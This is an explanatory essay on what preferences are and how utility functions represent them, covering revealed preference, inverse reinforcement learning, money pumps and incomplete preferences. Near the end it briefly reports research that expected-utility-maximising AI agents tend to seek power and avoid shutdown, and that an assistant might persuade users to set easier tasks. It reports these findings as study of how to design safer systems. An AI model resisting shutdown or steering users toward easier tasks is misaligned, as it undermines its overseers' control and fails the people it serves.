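The theorem needs some such restriction on the functions, because a function that gives every basket the same number would fit any record. Economists then use the fitted functions to predict unobserved choices. Beck quotes Bernheim and Rangel's description of the usual procedure, in which an economist picks a family of utility functions, estimates the one that best matches the observed choices, and assumes that people will maximise it when they face new menus.

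### When the menu changes the option

Violating the weak axiom isn't always a mistake. In the encyclopedia's example, a dinner guest named Erna can take the last apple in the fruit basket or go without dessert, and she politely goes without. She would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. Another guest would rather stay for tea than go home, but he goes home when his friend offers him a choice of tea or cocaine, because he learns something about the visit from the offer of cocaine.

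Amartya Sen argued from cases like these in 1993 that we can't tell whether a person's choices are consistent without knowing what the person is trying to do. Erna's choices make sense because she wants fruit but doesn't want to take the last piece.

One can defend the weak axiom by describing the options more finely, so that "the last apple" and "an apple when there is other fruit" count as different options. This might also explain Mara's unexpected dinner. Perhaps all three options are available only on Fridays, when her closest friend comes to dinner, and she prefers a Friday dinner to any concert. But the observer has to decide which changes of menu matter, just as a researcher has to decide which changes of wording do. If every change of menu made the options different, no choices could violate the axiom.

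### What the utility function describes

We derive utility numbers from choices in the same way whatever we take the numbers to represent. Behaviourists take them to summarise what Mara chooses or would choose, while mentalists take them to describe a state of her mind that helps to cause those choices.

Beck distinguishes the behaviourist view from two other things people call "revealed preference theory": the mathematical research programme that Samuelson started, and the claim that economists should use only choices as evidence. Someone could accept that claim and still believe that preferences are mental states for which choices happen to be the only usable evidence.

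Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, accuse behaviourists of confusing the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Their main target is a 2008 defence of "mindless economics" by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who held that two economic theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply with the example of archaeologists, whose evidence is broken pots but whose theories are about how people lived. They also see no reason for economists to ignore what people say, or brain measurements, if these prove informative.

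Sen raised a related objection in 1977 with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains that he would have taken the small one, the second asks why he is complaining, since he got the small one. But a boy who would take the small apple out of politeness may still want the large one, so his choice alone doesn't show which apple he wants.

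In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable". One of his reasons is that people have preferences between things they can't choose between. A voter chooses only how to vote, but she votes as she does because she prefers that one candidate win. Economists who study games also need to know how a player ranks outcomes that only her opponent can bring about. Behaviourists can appeal to what she would choose if the outcome were up to her. Hausman answers that a disposition to choose something if one believed it to be available is already a mental state.

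Another objection is that behaviourist explanations are circular. If Mara's preference for concerts just is her habit of choosing them, then her preference can't explain why she chose one last night. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that a theory can explain facts without identifying their causes, by bringing many of them under one pattern. A utility function that covers hundreds of purchases would do that. This seems a good defence of what economists do with large data sets, though it is less help in explaining why Mara went out on a particular evening.

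### Choices reveal preferences only given beliefs

Beck repeats an example from Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. An observer who knew only what Sam ate would conclude that she likes eating wasabi by the spoonful, and would probably be wrong about what she does next. Similarly, if Mara goes to the concert because she wrongly believes that her friends have cancelled dinner, she hasn't chosen it over dinner, because she didn't think dinner was an option.

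A choice generally depends on both what a person wants and what she thinks will happen. Many combinations of wants and beliefs lead to the same choice, so an observer can infer the wants only by knowing or assuming the beliefs. This seems to refute the idea that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) accepts the point about beliefs but denies that it refutes behaviourism. Thoma proposes that economists use beliefs only to describe the options. On this view, Sam chose "what she believed to be avocado", and her preference is still just a pattern in her choices between options described this way. According to Beck, Thoma requires the descriptions to agree with what the person believes about her options and to include any feature she perceives that would change her choice.

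This would also determine which differences between menus matter. If Mara chooses differently on Fridays because the friend is there, "Friday dinner" is a separate option, but the observer can ignore the colour of the restaurant's napkins if it doesn't affect her choice.

Beck objects that the second condition brings preferences back in. If a feature would change Mara's choice, the obvious reason is that she cares about it. To find out which features to include, the observer therefore needs the same information about her motives that Thoma hoped to avoid. Thoma could reply that an observer can discover that a feature changes choices without asking why. That works for features the observer has seen both present and absent, but if a feature has never varied, the observer has to guess its effect, and would naturally do so from some idea of what Mara wants.

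In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma describes someone who drinks coffee one morning because she prefers the taste and tea the next because she wants to stay calm for an important meeting. A single consistent ranking of her options has to distinguish coffee before a meeting from coffee on an ordinary day. As Beck reports the argument, Thoma doubts that people usually form such specific attitudes before they choose, and concludes that the preferences in economists' models aren't mental states. Beck replies that mental states don't have to be conscious, and that whatever mechanism makes the person switch to tea could count as her preference, even if only part of it is active on most mornings.

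Beck adds a case in which a utility function is correct on one reading and wrong on the other. Suppose we observe this coffee drinker only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea correctly describes everything she has done, but it misdescribes what produces her choices and will make a bad prediction on the morning of her next meeting. Behaviourists can say that they meant to include the choices she would make on such mornings, but past choices don't show what those are.

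In *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* (2020), a reply to Dietrich and List, Christopher Clarke denies that a sharp line separates functionalists from behaviourists. Dietrich and List are functionalists, who identify a mental state by the role it plays, such as what triggers it and what behaviour it leads to. Clarke argues that functionalist claims about preferences reduce to claims about which inputs lead to which outputs, a kind of claim that behaviourists already accept. If he is right, the useful question is which inputs a model of choice should include, and economists can answer it differently for different purposes.

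### Decisions first and preferences afterwards

In *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020), the AI safety researcher Gordon Worley treats preferences as statistical regularities in what an agent does, a position that fits neither camp. Some process in Mara produces her decisions, and her preference for concerts is a pattern that she or someone else can find in them afterwards. On the usual view, her preference comes first and produces the decisions.

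This resembles behaviourism, but behaviourists are content not to study the decision process, whereas Worley thinks the process is what matters. He uses "values" for the inputs that determine the decision. His best guess is that these inputs are valence, roughly how good or bad things feel, and he concludes that finding out what people value is a problem for neuroscience.

Worley admits that his ordering isn't completely right, because people notice their own preferences and act on them. Mara may realise that she always chooses concerts and so buy a season ticket. A commenter on the agenda made the deeper objection that if a preference is a pattern in how the decision process works, the two are descriptions of the same thing at different levels of detail, and neither comes before the other. On this view, the more detailed description may also obscure what we wanted to know. A complete account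 of Mara's neurons wouldn't mention concerts unless somebody worked out which patterns of activity were about them.

Dietrich and List defend a similar separation of levels in economics. They agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists shouldn't replace the study of decisions with the study of brains, but they think minds, unlike brains, are at the right level for explaining choices.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

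Computer scientists try to infer utility from choices when they want a machine to learn what a person is trying to achieve. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised this problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives a number to each step an agent takes, and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning takes the behaviour as given and looks for a reward function that would make it the best thing to do.

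Ng and Russell showed exactly which reward functions are consistent with an agent's choices in a world with a finite number of situations. In each situation, the agent's action must lead to at least as much expected reward over time as any other available action. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, so a computer can search for solutions quickly.

Even if an agent is perfectly rational, several different reward functions can account for its behaviour. One that gives zero to everything always does, because it makes every course of action equally good. Afriat's theorem avoids the same problem by requiring utility to increase. Ng and Russell dealt with it by preferring reward functions under which any departure from the observed behaviour would lose a lot of reward, and among these, ones with small rewards. These are sensible rules of thumb, but the behaviour doesn't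 imply them.

Later researchers usually assumed that people choose better options more often but sometimes make errors. In one common version, the odds of choosing one option over another depend on the difference between their utilities. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for the concert, dinner and studying, and a typical noise level, Mara would choose dinner about a quarter of the time when offered all three. Her choice of dinner, which no utility function could fit without allowing for errors, can now be explained as a mistake. This makes the method usable on real data, but it treats every mistake as random, and many human mistakes are systematic.

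### Planners and rewards

If people make systematic mistakes, an observer has to work out both what they want and how they go wrong. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that the observer cannot infer both from behaviour alone.

One model divides a person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what she wants. The planner is everything that leads from what she wants to what she does, including her reasoning, habits and biases. A planner p takes a reward function R as input and returns a policy, which specifies what she would do in every situation. If her actual policy is π, a pair (p, R) fits her behaviour when p(R) = π.

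The first step of the argument is that, for any reward function, some planner maps it to Mara's policy π. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns π. So even a record of Mara's behaviour in every situation she could face would not rule out any hypothesis about what she wants.

Three pairs show how far apart the hypotheses can be. All of them fit the three choices Mara made between pairs of evenings.

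| How Mara decides | Studying | Dinner | Concert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Picks the lowest reward | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Follows a fixed habit whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, Mara loves concerts and is good at getting what she wants. In the second, she wants to study but consistently does the opposite. In the third, she wants nothing in particular. The rewards in the second row match her original ranking. If she tells people that ranking, they may find the second row quite believable, since many students say they want to work and then go out. A machine trying to help her would buy her concert tickets if the first row were correct and hide them from her if the second were.

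When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. The second step of the argument is that this principle does not favor a sensible account of Mara, with ordinary desires and ordinary human failings, because that account is no simpler than the strange alternatives.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Write K for this length, and let (p, R) be any pair that fits Mara's behaviour, including the sensible one. A program that produces p and R can be extended to produce her policy by running p on R. The extension has some fixed length a, so

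K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a.

A program for her policy can in turn be extended to produce a strange pair. For example, it can define a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for doing anything else, and add a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This extension also has a fixed length, b, so

K(strange pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b.

Neither a nor b depends on how complicated Mara is, so the sensible pair can be simpler than the strange one by at most a small fixed amount. The same reasoning applies to the planner that minimises reward and the planner that ignores it.

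Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the sensible pair is probably more complex than the strange ones. It generates Mara's policy, so it contains all the information in that policy, and it also specifies which of her actions are mistakes. The strange pairs leave out that extra information. If the sensible pair is more complex, a learner that favours simplicity would tend to reject it.

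Given any planner p, we can define a planner −p that reverses the sign of the reward it receives and then does what p would do. Running −p on −R gives the same behaviour as running p on R, even when p and R are the correct planner and reward. Reversing the sign twice adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so we can't use Occam's razor to distinguish a person from someone with exactly opposite desires.

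### How much the argument leaves open

The bound on complexity holds only up to the fixed amount a + b, which depends on the programming language. In a language designed to describe human psychology briefly, the sensible pair might be the simplest. But whoever designed that language would build into it the assumptions about human minds that simplicity was supposed to make unnecessary.

Functionalists can object to the mirror image more directly. If a mental state reliably leads Mara to seek out concerts, enjoy them and plan her week around them, it is hard to see how it could be an aversion to concerts. On this view, the reversed pair describes the same person with the words "want" and "avoid" swapped. This is a strong reply to the hypothesis that all of Mara's desires are reversed, but it doesn't address the hypothesis that she is rational about most things but goes to too many concerts.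 People do differ in this way, so an observer still has to decide which of her choices reflect what she wants.

More evidence may help, as Dietrich and List would recommend. Mara's regrets, her promises to herself and her brain activity all seem relevant to whether she overdoes the concerts. But treating regret as a sign that she made a mistake is an assumption, since she may just enjoy complaining the next morning. Armstrong similarly argued in 2020 that even with complete access to a person's brain, someone would still have to say which parts of the mechanism count as preferences and which as planning. Worley also lists the need for such assumptions among the problems with inferring preferences from behaviour.

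People infer each other's preferences from behavior every day, so the argument can't mean that the task is hopeless. We assume that others are roughly like us, and we usually agree about when somebody has given in to temptation. Researchers can build such assumptions into their programs, as Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did in 2016. Their simulated pedestrian sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A program that assumed she was rational would infer that she had wanted doughnuts from that shop all along. Their program also allowed for her overvaluing immediate pleasures, so it could infer that she preferred the café and gave in on the way.

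A more ambitious approach is to learn the biases from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with simulated agents, training a neural network to imitate the agents' planning while inferring their rewards. They still had to make some assumption, such as that the rewards in some tasks were known or that the agents were close to rational. Learning the planner gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network only approximated planning, and the accuracy lost as a result outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

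Small errors in the assumptions can matter too. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2023 that some standard methods are robust to a wrong estimate of how noisy a person's choices are, but not to a wrong estimate of how much she discounts the future. So the observer needs to know fairly accurately how impatient Mara is, not just that she is impatient.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, recommends replacing the noisy maximiser with models of people who make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Such a model restricts the possible planners, because each bias has to be a reasonable shortcut. This excludes a planner that always picks the worst option, since no shortage of time or memory would make that sensible. The model may be less suitable for addiction or self-deception, where the mistakes don't obviously save effort.

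The problem is easier when the agent is a machine whose designers know how it learned. In a 2025 paper, Jared Joselowitz and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models trained to avoid toxic text. The reward functions they recovered predicted human preferences with up to about 80% accuracy, but they also found that different reward functions could explain the same model's behaviour. With these models, researchers can compare an inferred reward with the one used in training. Mara has no known training reward, so an observer can check a guess about what she wants only against more of her behaviour, including what she says.

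## Idealised preferences as utilities over gambles

People's choices can rest on mistaken beliefs or careless thinking, so many philosophers and economists care less about what people choose than about what they would prefer if they were well informed and reasoned well. They usually represent these idealised preferences with a utility function, often a cardinal one, in which the relative sizes of differences in utility are meaningful.

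### What a better-informed Mara would want

Richard Brandt proposed in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind. If Mara wants to go to concerts only because she wrongly thinks it impresses her friends, her desire would probably fade if she did this.

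Peter Railton's 1986 version is based on what a fully informed Mara would want the actual Mara to want. A fully informed Mara already knows everything in the textbook and has no reason to study, but she might still advise the actual Mara to stay in and read it.

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour, which may rest on mistakes, from their true preferences. People's true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing.

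In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to AI under the name "coherent extrapolated volition". A powerful AI system would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act on these wishes where they agree.

These descriptions don't require numbers. Harsanyi used numbers to define the good of a society as the average of its members' utilities, and an average needs numbers whose differences are meaningful. But there is also an argument that idealised preferences must take this numerical form. Gaps and cycles in preferences seem to result from ignorance or confusion, so someone with neither would have a complete and transitive ranking. If her preferences about risk were also consistent, then by a theorem, numerical utilities could represent them.

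### Turning gambles into numbers

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that theorem in the 1940s. It concerns gambles, which give each possible outcome a probability. A sure outcome counts as a gamble with a probability of 1. We can write pX + (1−p)Z for a gamble that leads to X with probability p and otherwise to Z. Thornley (2023) states the theorem's four axioms in *There are no coherence theorems*. Two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to gambles, and the other two are as follows.

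- Independence: if X is strictly better than Y, then pX + (1−p)Z is strictly better than pY + (1−p)Z, for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if X is strictly better than Y and Y is strictly better than Z, then some mixture of X and Z is strictly better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is strictly worse than Y. Both mixtures must give X and Z some chance.

By the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if she ranks gambles by their expected utility under some utility function u. We find a gamble's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results.

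Suppose that after reflection Mara ranks studying (S) best and the concert (C) worst. We can set u(S) = 1 and u(C) = 0. To find a number for dinner (D), we ask her to compare it with gambles that give her S with probability p and otherwise C. For example, she could try for a seat in the library, knowing she will end up at the concert if the library is full.

When p is near 1 she prefers the gamble, and when p is near 0 she prefers dinner. Independence implies that a higher chance of S is always better, so her preference switches at a single value of p. Suppose this is 0.6. She can't strictly prefer the gamble at exactly 0.6, because by continuity she would still prefer it at a slightly lower chance of S, and the switch would then be below 0.6. Similarly, she can't strictly prefer dinner. By completeness she must be indifferent, so we set u(D) = 0.6.

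These numbers let us predict her preferences between gambles she has never considered. For example, suppose a gamble gives her a 0.5 chance of dinner, a 0.2 chance of studying and a 0.3 chance of the concert. The axioms let us replace dinner with the gamble she finds equally good, which is a 0.6 chance of studying and otherwise the concert. Her total chance of studying is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.5, which is also the expected utility of the original gamble. She must therefore prefer the original gamble to a 0.45 chance of studying with the concert otherwise. We can reduce any gamble over her three evenings to a chance of studying in this way, and that chance always equals the gamble's expected utility.

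### What the numbers add

Mara's ranking alone gave us no reason to choose between the utilities (2, 1, 0) and (100, 1, 0) for S, D and C. Her preferences over gambles rule out both, because the first would make dinner as good as a 0.5 chance of studying and the second as good as a 0.01 chance, and the correct chance is 0.6. Both (5, 3, 0) and (15, 13, 10) give 0.6.

To see how much freedom is left, let w be any function whose expected values match her preferences. She is indifferent between dinner and the gamble, so w(D) = 0.6 × w(S) + 0.4 × w(C). The same reasoning applies to any other outcome x, with u(x) in place of 0.6, so

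w(x) = w(C) + (w(S) − w(C)) × u(x).

We can choose any value for w(C), which sets the zero point, and any positive value for w(S) − w(C), which sets the scale. These two choices determine the rest of the function. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same two ways. In every function that fits, the step from the concert to dinner is one and a half times as big as the step from dinner to studying.

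The 0.6 came from Mara's attitude to gambles, so it may reflect caution as well as how much she likes dinner. If she dislikes taking chances, she will demand a high probability of S before she gives up a sure dinner. We therefore can't conclude that she would gain one and a half times as much happiness from the first step as from the second. We also can't use these numbers to compare her with someone else, because each person's zero point and scale are arbitrary. Harsanyi needed further assumptions about comparing people before he could average their utilities.

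The theorem takes the probabilities as given. Theorems by Leonard Savage and by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker derive them from preferences too.

### Would reflection lead to the axioms?

Maurice Allais challenged the independence axiom with questions about large sums of money, and Savage then tested his own preferences against it. In Savage's version of the questions, someone draws one of 100 tickets.

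| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. These preferences violate independence, because gambles 1 and 2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, gambles 3 and 4 also pay the same as each other on those tickets, and on the first 11 tickets the choice between 1 and 2 is the same as the choice between 3 and 4. Savage had these preferences at first. He then set out the tickets as above, decided he had made a mistake and changed his mind about gambles 3 and 4.

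When Slovic and Tversky gave people written arguments for both answers in 1974, most of those who had violated independence continued to violate it. If everyone changed their minds as Savage did, we could expect idealised preferences to satisfy the axiom. Anyone who thinks these people should have changed their minds needs a reason besides the fact that some people do.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tries to give a money-pump argument for every axiom by showing that people who violate it can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. The person must know all the offers in advance, because losing money to a better-informed dealer need not be a sign of irrationality.

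This requirement undermines the familiar story of the stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If she starts with A and knows the dealer will offer her C, then B, then A again, she can reason backwards from the last offer. She would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would mean paying to exchange C for A. She prefers C to A, so she accepts the first swap, refuses the second and keeps C.

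Gustafsson gets around this by asking for payment first. Suppose Mara prefers studying to dinner, dinner to the concert and the concert to studying. She plans to study, and a dealer makes her these offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay a dollar and keep your evening of study.
2. Swap studying for dinner.
3. Swap studying for the concert.

If she reached the last offer, she would take the concert. The second offer is therefore a choice between dinner now and the concert later, and she would take dinner. The first offer is then a choice between having dinner and paying a dollar to study. If a dollar matters little to her, she pays it, although she could have studied for free by refusing every offer.

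A similar scheme works against people with Allais's preferences. Suppose Mara holds gamble 4, and the dealer will offer to swap it for a sure $500,000 if the ticket drawn is among the first 11. She would accept, since she prefers the sure sum to a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. But accepting would turn gamble 4 into gamble 3, which she likes less. So she pays the dealer a dollar before the draw not to make the offer, when she could have kept gamble 4 for free by refusing the offer.

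Gustafsson offers only what he calls almost a money-pump argument for continuity. His example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but who wouldn't accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar. She would pay a fixed amount to remove even the smallest risk. That seems excessive, since most people will risk crossing a road to buy a candy bar. But it falls short of a money pump because she isn't paying for something she could have had for free.

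All these arguments assume that at each step people choose what they then prefer. Mara could escape the dealer by resolving to refuse every offer and keeping that resolution. Gustafsson replies that she would then be choosing the option she likes less, all things considered, which is irrational in itself. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, points out that such escapes leave her preferences cyclic, and argues that they also work against a newer version of the argument that doesn't depend on a sequence of trades. Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, show that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be immune to money pumps. So avoiding exploitation is not, by itself, a reason to satisfy the axioms. The argument also depends on a view about how a rational person should act on her preferences over time.

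### A money pump for gaps

Mara has a ticket for a concert with free drinks (C+), which she prefers to the same concert without them (C). She can't rank dinner against either, which the small-improvement argument takes to show a gap in her preferences rather than indifference. A dealer offers her dinner in exchange for C+, and she agrees because she has no preference against it. The dealer then offers her C in exchange for dinner, and she agrees again. She now has C when she could have kept C+. If even a fully reflective person can lose out like this, gaps seem to be a defect that idealisation should remove.

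But her preferences don't require her to accept either swap. Thornley suggests that she never choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has given up C+, she refuses to exchange dinner for C.

This rule never requires her to act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming. Suppose she can give up X to choose later between Y and Z. Because she foresees this choice, she gives up X only if at least one of them is not worse than X. If Y is worse than X, she must choose Z under the rule. That would conflict with her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and she would not have given up X.

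Gustafsson objects that the rule gives weight to C+, which Mara can no longer get when she is choosing between dinner and C. In his view, a rational choice depends only on the options still available, and she has no preference between dinner and C. If so, choosing C would not be irrational, and her mistake was accepting the first swap, which exposed her to the risk.

He then turns this caution against her. Suppose a few dollars aren't enough to settle her choice between dinner and the concert with drinks. The dealer makes her four offers, again stopping when she accepts one:

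1. Pay $1 and keep your ticket.
2. Pay $2 and keep your ticket.
3. Swap your ticket for dinner.
4. Swap your ticket for dinner and pay $1.

Mara might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third therefore risks getting the same dinner for a dollar more, and can't lead to anything she prefers to dinner, so a cautious Mara would accept the third. At the second offer she might pay $2 or wait for dinner. Refusing the first therefore risks paying $2 instead of $1, and again can't lead to anything she prefers. So she pays $1, although she could have kept the ticket for free by refusing all four offers.

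With Thornley's rule, she wouldn't need this caution. Once she has refused a free dinner, she won't pay $1 for it, and once she has refused to pay $1, she won't pay $2. Gustafsson accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required her to stick to such a plan, but he doesn't see what would be irrational about abandoning it.

His argument is weakest when applied to someone who knows that she will follow the rule. He holds that she must still take precautions, because whether her present choice is rational can't depend on what she actually does later. But if Mara is certain that she will refuse the fourth offer, it seems odd to demand that she pay to protect herself from accepting it. One could equally conclude that rational choices may depend on more than the options still ahead.

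Thornley and Gustafsson also ask different questions. Thornley asks whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, and for his purposes it is enough that a system could easily follow the rule. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, which matters more for idealised preferences. His arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they also depend on whether rationality requires it.

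### Does the rule fill the gaps anyway?

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns the idea into a general theory. Under Petersen's rule, an agent considers whole plans, sets aside the unacceptable ones and follows any remaining plan that was not worse than another acceptable plan available earlier. Agents who follow this rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when chance affects the outcomes.

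The proofs need only Suzumura consistency, not full transitivity. Suzumura consistency forbids cycles that contain at least one strict preference. A relation has this property exactly when it can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires no more than this. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, also argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can act rationally over time, using the example of a choice between a scuba diving holiday and a safari.

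John Wentworth replied in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that such a rule only moves the problem. In his view, the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that favour this plan.

Petersen answers that picking an option is different from preferring it. If Mara can have C, C+ or dinner, she may pick either C+ or dinner. Picking dinner today doesn't show that she prefers it to C+, because she might pick C+ from the same menu next week. If an agent later faces options it had never considered, the rule can make it act as if it had filled some gaps in its preferences, but Petersen proves that this effect is limited.

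They were discussing how to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown because they have no preference about when it happens. For that purpose Wentworth seems right to focus on behaviour, since a machine that has settled on a plan to keep running is dangerous whether or not it prefers that plan. Petersen agrees that gaps alone don't make a machine safe. But we need the distinction between picking and preferring if we want to know what Mara would judge better after reflection.

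### A set of utility functions

If idealised preferences can have gaps, they need a different type. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that we can still find a weaker kind of utility function without completeness. Whenever Mara prefers one gamble to another, the one she prefers has the higher expected utility, but we can't tell from the utilities which pairs she has ranked.

In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok represented incomplete preferences over gambles with a set of utility functions. X ≽ Y holds exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as much expected utility as Y. They kept transitivity and independence, and used a somewhat stronger version of continuity. Families of functions can describe incomplete rankings of sure options in the same way.

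Suppose that, however long she reflects, Mara prefers dinner to a gamble when the chance of S is 0.4 or less, prefers the gamble when it is 0.7 or more, and has no view in between. Two utility functions together represent these preferences. Both give S a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, but one gives dinner 0.4 and the other 0.7. Functions that give dinner a utility between 0.4 and 0.7 are unnecessary, because they agree with these two whenever these two agree with each other.

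An even chance of dinner or the concert has an expected utility of 0.2 under one function and 0.35 under the other. Both functions rank this gamble above a 0.1 chance of studying with the concert otherwise, so she prefers it. The first function ranks it below a 0.3 chance of studying with the concert otherwise, but the second ranks it above, so she has no preference between those two gambles.

Two functions can also represent the preferences that intervals couldn't, where Mara prefers the concert with drinks (C+) to the concert alone (C) and dinner with dessert (D+) to plain dinner (D), but can't rank either dinner against either concert. Suppose one function assigns 1, 2, 3 and 4 to C, C+, D and D+, and the other assigns 3, 4, 1 and 2. Both give C+ a higher value than C and D+ a higher value than D, but only the first gives the dinners higher values than the concerts. Separate intervals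 can't represent these preferences because they don't record which values belong to the same function.

Different sets of rankings can represent the same preferences. Following a theorem of Richard Bradley's, Petersen would include all five complete rankings of C, C+ and dinner that put C+ above C. Wentworth notes that a smaller set can determine the same comparisons. Here, we need only the ranking with dinner at the top and the one with dinner at the bottom.

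A set of utility functions can show which options are better, but it doesn't determine a choice when the functions rank the options differently. With a single utility function, any finite menu has a best option or a tie for best. With a set, Mara also needs a rule for choosing between options she can't rank. To avoid the money pump, that rule should take account of what she has already turned down.

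### The case against expected utility as the ideal

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that neither people nor machines need to maximise expected utility to be rational. They accept the replies to the money-pump argument against gaps in preferences, and add that these replies cast doubt on Gustafsson's principle that only the options still ahead matter. They say many decision theorists require only that a person could fill the gaps consistently.

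Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' example of a gap is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They think people make such decisions in stages, first evaluating the options by each of their values separately, then weighing the values against each other where they can, and then deciding. If this is right, people with more information may make better separate evaluations and still not know how much freedom is worth in money, so idealisation could leave the gap open.

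Gustafsson defends completeness as less demanding than it looks. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. Similarly, a pocket calculator can work out any sum without storing every answer. This accounts for options that Mara has never thought about, but not for those she has compared carefully and still can't rank.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that maximising expected utility takes too much computation. They cite a result by Modibo Camara that for a large class of utility functions, no practical procedure produces choices that satisfy the axioms and maximise utility. An agent has to either approximate the maximum or satisfy the axioms but score poorly on its original utility function. This is a good reason not to expect real machines to be perfect maximisers, but a weaker objection to idealised preferences, because an account of idealisation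 can assume unlimited time and memory.

They also object that expected utility theory is little help in predicting what an agent will do, because we can describe almost any behaviour, even doing nothing, as maximising some utility function. Nor can people use the theory to decide which preferences to have. Mara can use it to work out how to pursue what she cares about, but not to decide whether to care about equality or the lives of animals.

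Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add two practical arguments against giving machines complete preferences. First, such a machine may steer people towards particular careers or forms of society before they have decided which they prefer. Second, it may be unsafe, since researchers have shown that, for a wide range of utility functions, agents that maximise expected utility tend to seek power and avoid being shut down. This safety worry is in some tension with the point that doing nothing also counts as maximising. The danger comes from particular kinds of utility function, which one could try to avoid while keeping preferences complete.

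Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building general assistants that have complete preferences only within each sequence of tasks. An assistant that tries to maximise its total score across tasks has a reason to persuade its user to set easier ones. If it had no preference between histories with different tasks, it could try to do each task well without caring which tasks it gets. Wentworth's objection applies here too, since the assistant might behave as though it had completed its preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to engineer such preferences at scale, and they don't claim that safe machines must have them.

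### More than one ideal Mara

So far we have assumed that reflection would lead Mara to one set of preferences, with or without gaps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has some sympathy for the view that our idealised attitudes determine what is valuable for us, but he doubts that reflection always leads to a single result.

He contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose program contains its goal of making paperclips. We could give the robot more information and intelligence without changing its goal, and we could check whether the goal had changed. But we wouldn't need to idealise the robot to find its goal, because we could read its program. People have no program in which their values are written. Their desires, habits and judgements are mixed together and often conflict, and idealisation is supposed to produce a consistent set of values from them. So we can't choose the right idealisation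 process by checking that it preserves those values.

One of his examples is a novel that contains no false statements or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose Mara thinks of herself as an altruist and knows that the novel would change her too. She will think it taught her something if she reads it, and that it would have brainwashed her if she doesn't. Being fully informed seems to include having read it, but that doesn't show which reaction is correct.

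To ask her idealised self which process to trust, she would first have to know which process produces that self. She could instead rely on her present opinions about good reasoning, but these may be vague or conflicting.

A set of utility functions can represent some of this uncertainty. If several reasonable ways of reflecting all lead Mara to put studying first, but differ over whether dinner is worth 0.4 or 0.7, we can include both functions and rely on the comparisons they share. Yudkowsky's proposal to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree is similar. But we still have to decide which ways of reflecting count as reasonable. If we include one that leads Mara to put the concert first and studying last, even studying no longer ranks first in every function.

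## Reward functions over single steps

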